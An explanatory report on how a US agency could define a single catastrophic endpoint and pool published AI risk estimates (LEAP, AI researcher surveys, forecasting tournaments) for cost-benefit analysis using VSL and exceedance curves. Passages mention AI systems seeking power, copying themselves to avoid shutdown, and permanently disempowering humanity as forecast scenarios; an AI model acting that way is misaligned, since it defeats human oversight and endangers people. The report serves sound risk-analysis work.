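# Defining the catastrophic endpoint when pooling AI risk estimates for cost-benefit analysis

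## What a federal cost-benefit analysis needs from a risk estimate

Researchers and forecasters have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, but they define catastrophe differently. Some estimates are for human extinction. Others are for the deaths of billions of people, the deaths of a tenth of the population, or permanent disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses the ability to shape its own future but people may survive. A US federal agency that wanted to use these estimates to weigh a rule on AI would need one outcome with a dollar value, because agencies compare the costs and benefits of major rules in money.

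Suppose an agency finds three estimates of 3%, 5% and 10%, similar in size to those from surveys of AI researchers and forecasters. The 3% is the probability of human extinction, the 5% is the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the 10% is the probability of any event that kills at least a tenth of the people alive. Averaging the three gives 6%, which doesn't correspond to any defined event. The sources may not disagree, because extinction would also count as each of the broader events, so one person could consistently hold all three estimates.

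The agency therefore has to choose an endpoint before it calculates anything. An endpoint is the outcome whose probability someone is estimating, defined so that one can tell whether it has happened. "At least a tenth of the people alive die within five years" meets that standard because death records could settle the matter, although investigators would still have to establish that AI was the cause. "Existential catastrophe", which means an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential whether or not it kills everyone, meets it less well because survivors could disagree for generations about whether that potential was gone. An endpoint also needs a period, since a 5% chance of an event by 2100 is a very different risk from a 5% chance of the same event within ten years. Both are cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that the event happens at any time before the period ends.

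### The regulatory impact analysis

US agencies assess the costs and benefits of major rules in regulatory impact analyses. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required these assessments since 1993, and earlier orders required them before that (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The requirements are heaviest for rules with effects of about $100 million a year or more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the guidance for the analyses, and its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews them.

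The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a typical cost-benefit analysis in October 2026, for a proposed change to its standards for oil and gas wells. The *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) begins with a baseline, the requirements that would apply if the agency did nothing. It then covers the industry, the costs of compliance, and the changes in emissions and their effects on health, and ends by comparing costs and benefits. The summary gives the economic effects for 2027 to 2050 in 2024 dollars and the change in emissions in a separate table. EPA discusses in words the provisions it could not quantify.

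No federal agency has yet issued a rule on catastrophic risk from AI, so the agency in what follows is hypothetical. Its analysis would need the same basic product as any other rule that lowers the chance of a disaster:

benefit = reduction in probability × size of the harm × dollar value per unit of harm

The estimated benefit of a rule that reduces AI risk depends on how the catastrophe is defined. A rule might lower the probability of some AI catastrophe from 3% to 2.9%. If the catastrophe would kill 34 million US residents, about a tenth of the population, the rule prevents 34,000 expected deaths. (Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up.) At $10 million per death, a round number, the benefit is $340 billion. If the catastrophe is human extinction and the probabilities are the same, the harm rises to 340 million US deaths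 and the benefit to $3.4 trillion. If it is a permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies, the same formula gives a benefit of zero, although few people would call that outcome harmless.

The probability in the formula is a reduction in risk, whereas a survey figure such as 3% is a level of risk. To calculate the reduction, the agency also needs the probability of the same event with the rule in force. It must also know what the survey respondents assumed. If they expected governments to regulate AI firmly in any case, their figure already includes some of the rule's effect and is the wrong baseline. A high level of risk does not by itself make a rule worth much, since a forecaster could put the risk at 10% and think the rule would not reduce it. The level does set an upper limit on how much risk a rule can remove.

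### The value of a statistical life

For rules that prevent deaths, the dollar value in the formula is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is based on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk.

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying from some hazard in the coming year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL in this group is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer: $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million. US agencies now use somewhat higher figures.

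The group pays for a small reduction in each member's risk of death. The life saved is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is, or even whether the hazard would kill exactly one person. If the 10,000 risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that the hazard kills no one, a 37% chance that it kills one person and a 26% chance that it kills two or more.

The $10 million reflects how people trade money for small changes in risk, not the price of a named person's life. Nobody in the example agreed to die for $10 million, and most people would refuse any sum on those terms. Nor could most of them raise $10 million to escape certain death. A person's payment of $1,000 against a small risk is therefore poor evidence of what they would do if death were certain. In its 2003 guidance, OMB limited the term "value of a statistical life" to small reductions in the risk of premature death. Analysts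 are not to apply it to an identifiable individual or to very large changes in one person's risk.

Because the VSL is a price per expected death, an agency can apply it only to an endpoint that it can convert into a number of deaths. Extinction converts directly. "At least a tenth of the population" gives only a minimum death toll. Permanent disempowerment cannot be converted without an assumption about how many people would die in the process.

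### Which guidance applies

OMB's guidance on regulatory impact analysis, Circular A-4, has had two versions, which differ on points that matter for a global and distant risk. OMB issued the original on September 17, 2003, and replaced it with a longer revision in November 2023, under President Biden. In *Executive Order 14192* (2025), signed on January 31, President Trump told the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 version, including its appendices, and reinstate the 2003 one.

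The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force. Cordes (2026), one of eight outside reviewers of the 2023 draft, writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the 2003 version has been restored and still gives useful guidance. OMB does not appear to have issued anything newer by early December 2026. The requirement to carry out the analyses also remains. As late as November, Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, relayed an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center for exempting tax and transfer rules from OIRA's requirement, which implies that the requirement was still in effect.

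Executive Order 14192 also introduced a budget for regulatory costs, under which an agency must identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever it proposes a new one. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* separates this budget from the analysis of a particular rule. The budget adds up costs and cost savings across rules, so an AI rule's benefits, even if very large, would count in its regulatory impact analysis but not in the budget.

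#### Effects at home and abroad

Under the 2003 text, an agency should focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States, and report any likely effects beyond the country's borders separately. Cordes points out that this limited agencies but never barred them from considering effects abroad. The 2023 revision was more open to considering such effects. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* lists among the changes an explanation of when agencies could consider global effects.

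Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk refer to humanity as a whole, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. Converting these estimates to U.S. deaths is simple for extinction, because everyone in the country dies. It is much harder for an endpoint such as the death of a tenth of the world's population, which is roughly 820 million people, more than twice the U.S. population. Such an event could kill every American or almost none, and the estimate would be equally correct either way. To fill in the main column of its analysis, the agency would have to assume how many of the deaths occur in the United States.

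The analysis can still include deaths abroad, which may have some value even on a strictly domestic view. Cordes suggests asking how much US citizens would pay for benefits to people in other countries. Research on environmental benefits indicates that they would pay something, though perhaps less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit received abroad. Cordes would have agencies report the domestic total alongside a range for foreign benefits, from a discounted figure up to the full amount. For a global catastrophe, the full foreign benefit would be much larger than the domestic total, since about 96% of the potential victims live outside the United States.

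#### Timing and uncertainty

Agencies discount future benefits, counting a dollar of benefit for less the later it arrives. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 lowered the discount rate to 2%, but the 2003 text is back in force, and OIRA again describes the circular as requiring results at both 3% and 7%. A benefit of $1 million that arrives in 25 years is worth about $610,000 today at 2%, $478,000 at 3% and $184,000 at 7%. An agency therefore has to know when the harm would occur as well as whether it would. A cumulative probability of 5% up to 2100 doesn't specify this, because it could describe a danger concentrated in the next decade or one spread evenly over the century. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit of preventing the harm would be very different in the two cases.

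A single best estimate would not be enough either, at least for a large rule. OMB introduced the 2003 guidelines to agencies in a March 2004 memorandum, and listed among the main changes a formal probability analysis for rules with an economic impact of more than a billion dollars. It added that it could return a rule to an agency if the analysis was deficient. The impact of a rule on the most advanced AI systems could well exceed a billion dollars, and the agency issuing it would then have to show how the benefit varies across the plausible range of risk estimates.

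#### Benefits without a price

Circular A-4 sets an order of preference for reporting benefits. Analysts should state a benefit in dollars where they can, and otherwise in physical units, such as the number of deaths or injuries. If they can do neither, they should describe the effect in words, explain why they could not measure it and consider whether it might change the ranking of the options. OMB also warns in the 2003 text that a net benefits figure can mislead when it omits an important effect. In such cases, analysts can use break-even analysis to work out how large an unpriced benefit would have to be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs.

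The preference for dollar values gives an agency a reason to define the endpoint as deaths, which the VSL can price. The agency must still describe the effects it can't price, so disempowerment and the loss of future generations would stay in the record. Agencies often fall short on both pricing and description. Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for more than 40 years, notes from OMB's annual reports to Congress that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some don't quantify benefits at all. She finds it unclear how much of this is due to missing data, lack of time and money, weak enforcement by OMB, or reluctance to undermine a policy the administration already favors. An AI rule with only partly priced benefits would therefore have many precedents, although few of those analyses would be good models for it.

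## What existing AI risk estimates measure

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk come from surveys, forecasting exercises and a few individuals who worked out their own figures. They cover outcomes from 50 deaths to human extinction, over periods from five to a thousand years. Most published results are medians, the middle answer when the answers are ranked. The mean is often much higher, because a few respondents give very high probabilities.

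The date of an estimate matters too, because AI has advanced faster than many forecasters expected. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that in 2022 a group of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. It is safest to treat estimates from before 2025 as historical, although several still matter because the main surveys since then have not repeated the question.

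### Deaths of more than a tenth of the population

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most recent estimates for a very large death toll. The institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability of a global catastrophe related to AI. An event counts if, within five years, deaths exceed a tenth of the population that was living when the five years began.

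The experts answered for two scenarios. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, their median is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%. An agency that wanted one figure would have to decide how likely each scenario is, and any scenarios in between. If the two scenarios were equally likely, the probability by 2100 would be roughly 6%.

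Some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their forecasts already include some government response.

The institute had asked about the same death toll in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, gives a median of 12% by 2100 for 30 AI experts and 2.13% for 88 superforecasters. For 2030, the medians were 0.35% and 0.01%. The 2022 experts gave a slightly higher figure for 2100 than the 2026 experts gave for rapid progress, but the panels were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether opinion has changed.

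Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers, a method they call reciprocal scoring. The best fifth of each group by this measure gave lower medians, 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, although that fifth included only five experts. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another. They may know each other's views well, which would not make them better judges of AI.

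#### Whether ordinary deaths count

About 4% of the people alive today, more than 300 million, will die within five years from old age, disease and other everyday causes. To reach the 10%, an AI catastrophe would have to kill about 500 million more people if those deaths count, and about 820 million if they don't.

The institute's summary of the LEAP question does not make clear whether only deaths caused by AI count. The catastrophe has to be AI-related, but the threshold is the share of people who die during the period from any cause. The institute also describes the event as one "directly caused by AI", so most respondents probably had only AI deaths in mind. The tournament's AI question probably counted only deaths that AI caused, directly or indirectly, because its question on nuclear weapons counted only deaths that the weapons caused, either directly or through an effect such as nuclear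 winter. An agency would need the full resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened, before it converted either estimate into a number of deaths.

### Extinction

The tournament's participants also estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The median probability of this happening by 2100 was 3% among 29 experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, respectively.

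The limit of 5,000 survivors makes the outcome easy to check, but it excludes some extremely deadly events. An event that killed 99% of humanity would not count, because about 82 million people would still be alive. Some participants thought survivors were likely, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend resources killing them. A forecaster could therefore give extinction a low probability while expecting something almost as deadly.

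After the tournament, the organizers asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The original figures therefore partly reflect participants' doubt in 2022 about whether such AI would arrive in time. The comparison is inexact because the later question referred only to "human extinction" and gave no population limit.

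Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts on global risks in 2008. Their respondents put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 at 5%, and gave the same figure for extinction. They seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. They gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing a billion people but only a 1% chance of causing extinction.

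### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The most widely quoted survey combines two outcomes in one question. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

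- 1,321 researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause this outcome, with no time limit. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- 661 gave the probability that it would result from human inability to control future advanced AI systems, also with no time limit. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
- 655 gave the probability that future AI advances would cause it within the next 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

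Taken literally, the first two results are incoherent. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome cannot be more likely to happen that way than through AI advances in general. Each person answered only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves. People tend to answer in round numbers, and if the middle of a group falls near the boundary between 5% and 10%, a small difference between samples can double the median. The wording may also have had an effect, since naming a cause makes it easier to imagine. An agency should not treat the gap between 5% and 10% as information about the risk.

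Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, points out that this is a single experiment. It adds that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

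#### How much of the 5% is extinction

The survey can't show how the 5% divides between extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts accepts this, and says there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. Several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and AI researchers often express more concern about issues other than extinction. The distinction matters a great deal to an agency that can price only deaths, though it mattered little to the organizers, who wanted to know about any outcome that would effectively be the end for humanity.

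Other writers often drop the second half of the question, as Gizmodo does in its headline *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The article then describes a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, although the median for the version of the question about losing control was 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, but on the same page it gives the survey's 14.4% mean as the risk of extinction within 100 years. An agency using figures from summaries like these would apply a price per death to outcomes that many respondents may have expected people to survive.

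#### How far the answers spread

The median also does not show how much AI researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) shows that the middle 90% of their answers to the survey's general question ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, as 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. An agency should not count this 10% as a separate estimate, since the models may have drawn on surveys the agency already has.

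In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 the general question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its answers don't indicate wider opinion. The added instruction is still useful because it gives respondents something close to the baseline that a regulatory analysis needs, whereas Grace and colleagues left their respondents to make their own assumptions about regulation.

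At a February 2026 summit of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 people estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean 34% and the range 5% to 95%. Most of those invited already took the risk seriously, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2023 survey.

The question did not mention AI, so nuclear war or a pandemic could also count. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. The 25% therefore combines answers about different outcomes.

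### Existential catastrophe

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120. He used the term in the broad sense given earlier, which includes outcomes with many survivors. He put the risk from all causes together at one in six.

Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, built his estimate for 2070 from a chain of steps. He gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous, and an 80% chance of strong incentives to use them. He then gave a 40% chance that systems which do not seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth step was a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power with severe effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage. Each probability assumes that the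 earlier steps have happened, so Carlsmith multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Adding two further conditions, that nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered and that this would be an existential catastrophe, lowered the estimate to about 5%.

Carlsmith's chain gives two probabilities, neither of which is for a number of deaths. Hadshar lists one of them, the 14% for $1 trillion of damage, beside the tournament's estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity, and explains the difference in a footnote. At the $10 million per death used earlier, $1 trillion of damage is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, whereas a tenth of humanity is 820 million people. In the comparison for extinction, the estimates range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000. Much of that disagreement is real, but Ord's figure is not for extinction.

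#### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people disagree so strongly about AI risk. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them. Eleven participants were "skeptics" (nine of them superforecasters) who had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were "concerned", mainly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments, held video calls and revised their forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

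They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse would count if one of the following began before 2100 and continued without a break for at least a million years:

- world economic output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, about 1% of its level in 2022
- a human population below one million

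The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. As with LEAP, some of these forecasts factor in an expected government response.

Most of the participants' disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, but they also looked for events that would settle part of it by then. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

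To test whether the two groups disagreed mainly about the chance of survivors, the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The concerned group's forecast was 32 times the skeptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was larger, at 31 compared with about 20. An agency multiplying probabilities by deaths would find a larger dispute about the 60% outcome, because the gap in percentage points determines the gap in expected deaths.

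#### Why the definition leaves out dystopia

The researchers wanted a definition closer to Ord's, with "unrecoverable dystopia" as a third kind of existential catastrophe. After several expert interviews, they still had no satisfactory rule for deciding whether such a dystopia had occurred. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, so the researchers dropped the third category.

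This left out some outcomes that people fear most. If AI took control of the world but the economy grew and billions of people survived, neither condition for collapse would apply. The same is true of a permanent totalitarian state. One concerned participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe because they had come to think this kind of AI takeover was more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledged that its separate definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. In later discussion, the researchers said the hard part was defining AI control of resources and power. One suggestion was to ask whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans.

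#### A wider outcome over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction caused by AI, whether deliberately, by accident or through human misuse; a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human ones); and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

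The two groups differed mainly on timing. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Their agreement over a thousand years would hardly affect a cost-benefit analysis, because at a 3% discount rate, a loss of $1 trillion in 2450 is equivalent to a loss of about $3.6 million today. The outcome also includes low well-being, which might involve no deaths.

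### Smaller events and "catastrophic harm"

LEAP also covered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

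At $10 million per death, the 50 deaths in this threshold are worth $500 million, or 1/200 of the $100 billion loss that also meets it. An agency that read the 62% as the chance of a $100 billion loss could greatly overstate a rule's benefits, since the event might be a single accident that kills about 50 people.

The same problem affects *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT and the University of Queensland that calls its highest level of harm "catastrophic". The researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and showed them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk could be over the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale harm to things like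 privacy or democratic norms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists all ten areas of harm that the scale covered.

If governments and companies continued as they were, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest mean was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The mean for false or misleading information was 12.8%, which is easier to understand if the experts were thinking about damage to democracy or the economy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one area of harm and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Even the two measurable thresholds are far apart. If each death is valued at $10 million, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial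 threshold.

Adding the 24 probabilities together would also be a mistake, because one event could fall under several risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. They compare their results with the tournament's estimates for 2030, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, and note that the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, while theirs was one million.

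Unlike the other estimates, the study includes a second set of answers for a world with "pragmatic" measures against AI risk. With these measures, the probability for dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points, to 12%. This is the kind of risk reduction that the benefit formula requires. However, Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so experts may have imagined different policies, and the harm could be anything from a financial loss to a million deaths or more.

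### The estimates side by side

Results are medians unless marked as means. Where two groups appear, their results are listed in the same order. Estimates from before 2025 are labeled "history".

| Outcome | Source | Date | Respondents | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | 2026 | AI experts | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
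| More than 10% of people die within five years | Hadshar (tournament) | 2022, history | 30 experts; 88 superforecasters | By 2100 | 12%; 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023, history | 11 concerned; 11 skeptics | By 2100 | 32%; 1% |
| Superintelligent AI kills a billion people | Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008, history | Experts on global risks | By 2100 | 5% |
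| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Hadshar (tournament) | 2022, history | 29 experts; 88 superforecasters | By 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023, history | 11 concerned; 11 skeptics | By 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Grace and colleagues | 2023, history | 1,321 AI researchers | No limit | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
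| The same, through inability to control AI | Grace and colleagues | 2023, history | 661 AI researchers | No limit | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
| The same, from any AI advances | Grace and colleagues | 2023, history | 655 AI researchers | 100 years | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not stated | Survey of summit attendees | 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Before 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
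| Existential catastrophe | Ord | 2020, history | One author | By 2120 | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | Carlsmith | 2022, history | One author | By 2070 | 5% |
| Extinction, halved population or very low well-being | Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023, history | 11 concerned; 11 skeptics | 1,000 years | 40%; 30% |
| A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable harm | Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | 272 experts | 2025–2030 | Means of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
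| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | 2026 | AI experts; superforecasters | By end of 2050 | 62%; 70% |

The choice of respondents can change a result as much as the choice of outcome. In the tournament, the experts gave extinction a higher probability than the superforecasters gave the death of a tenth of humanity, although extinction is a much narrower event. In 2026, however, superforecasters thought a small AI disaster by 2050 was more likely than the experts did.

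None of the estimates from 2025 or 2026 is for extinction alone. An agency that chose extinction as its endpoint would have to rely on forecasts from 2022 or earlier, or commission a new survey. It could use the LEAP results if it instead chose the death of a tenth of the population, but it would first have to estimate how likely rapid progress is and decide which deaths to count.

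## Converting different outcomes into expected deaths

An agency can put estimates of different outcomes on one scale by converting each into expected deaths. To do this, it needs the probability of the outcome and the share of people who would die if it happened. Forecasters have supplied many probabilities but few estimates of the share who would die.

### Which outcomes include others

Some outcomes defined by a death toll include others. Extinction would kill more than a billion people, and an event that kills a billion also kills at least a tenth of the population, as long as there are fewer than 10 billion people. If two estimates cover the same cause and period, the one for the more severe outcome should not be higher. An agency can use this rule to check its data, since a respondent who gives 5% for extinction and 3% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity has probably misread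 a question.

The five-year limit in many surveys creates an exception, because humanity could die out slowly, for example if people could no longer have children. AI might then never kill a tenth of the population within five years, and most people would die at the usual age. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, because people can live on after it and might find a technical remedy. A cost-benefit analysis that prices each premature death would put almost no value on preventing this kind of extinction. The calculations below assume that extinction kills people prematurely.

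Permanent disempowerment has no fixed place in the order because it could involve no deaths or billions of them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from extinction and from irreversible collapse, in which civilization permanently loses the capacity for a viable human future but people may survive. The three can overlap, but only extinction fixes the number of deaths. A collapse could leave a few thousand survivors or many millions.

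Sienicki and Sienicki also describe two routes to these endpoints. One goes through a disaster in which AI contributes to serious harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and civilization can't recover. Most of the deaths would come during the disaster. The other route leads to disempowerment without a disaster. People hand important decisions to AI systems, come to depend on them, and eventually have no realistic way to take the decisions back. Nobody has to die at any stage, and people might even remain prosperous. Delegation alone doesn't count as disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems.

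Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of either route. An agency could use their distinction to write better survey questions, but it would need another source for the probabilities.

### From probabilities to an expected share killed

For outcomes defined by a death toll, the agency can use an exceedance curve. The curve gives, for each share of the population, the probability that at least that share dies. The area under it is the expected share killed:

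expected share killed = ∫₀¹ P(at least a share x dies) dx

We can see why by dividing the population into 100 equal groups and imagining that every disaster kills group 1 first, then group 2, and so on. Group 30 dies only if the disaster kills at least 30% of people, so its risk is the height of the curve at 30%. Adding the risks of all 100 groups gives the expected number of groups killed, which is also the expected percentage of the population killed. As the groups get smaller, this percentage approaches the area under the curve. The order of the groups doesn't affect the total.

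The experts in the 2022 tournament supplied two points on the curve for AI by 2100. Their medians were 12% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity and 3% for extinction. They didn't say how likely the death tolls in between were, but the curve can never rise from left to right, because killing half the population also means killing a third of it. The two points therefore set limits on the area:

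- If every catastrophe short of extinction kills just 10% of people, the first 10 groups each face a 12% risk and the other 90 face a 3% risk. The expected share killed is (10 × 0.12) + (90 × 0.03) = 3.9 groups, or 3.9% of the population.
- If every such catastrophe kills nearly everyone, all 100 groups face a risk of about 12%, and the expected share is 12%.

For a figure between these limits, the agency has to assume a shape for the curve. One option is a power law, in which multiplying the death toll by a fixed factor always divides the probability by another fixed factor. The power law through the experts' two points is:

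P(at least a share x dies) = 0.03 × x^(−0.602)

The curve gives a 12% chance that at least a tenth of the population dies, a 4.6% chance that at least half does and a 3% chance of extinction. The area under the curve between a tenth and the whole population is about 4.5%. The first tenth adds another 1.2% (a tenth of 12%), because every catastrophe that counts kills at least that many people. Expected deaths are therefore about 5.7% of the population.

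With 8.2 billion people alive, the low, middle and high figures equal about 320 million, 470 million and 980 million expected deaths. The threefold range comes entirely from what the experts didn't say about catastrophes with survivors. Researchers often fit power laws to the death tolls of wars and natural disasters, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check the one used here against. The 5.7% is a convenient middle case, not the experts' own estimate.

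Applied to the superforecasters' estimates, the same method gives an expected share of about 0.56% to 2.1%, with 0.9% under a power law. The table also includes estimates from the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, and the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear weapons. The probabilities are the medians that Hadshar reports for 2100.

| Forecasters and risk | More than a tenth die | Extinction | Expected share, low | Expected share, power law | Expected share, high |
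|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.56% | 0.88% | 2.13% |
| Best-scoring fifth of experts, AI | 3% | 0.24% | 0.52% | 0.92% | 3% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, AI | 1.82% | 0.088% | 0.26% | 0.48% | 1.82% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.47% | 0.84% | 4% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But if deaths follow a power law, the expected deaths from the two are nearly equal, because the superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. An agency that ranked risks by the probability of a catastrophe would therefore put nuclear weapons well ahead of AI, while one that used expected deaths would rank them about equally.

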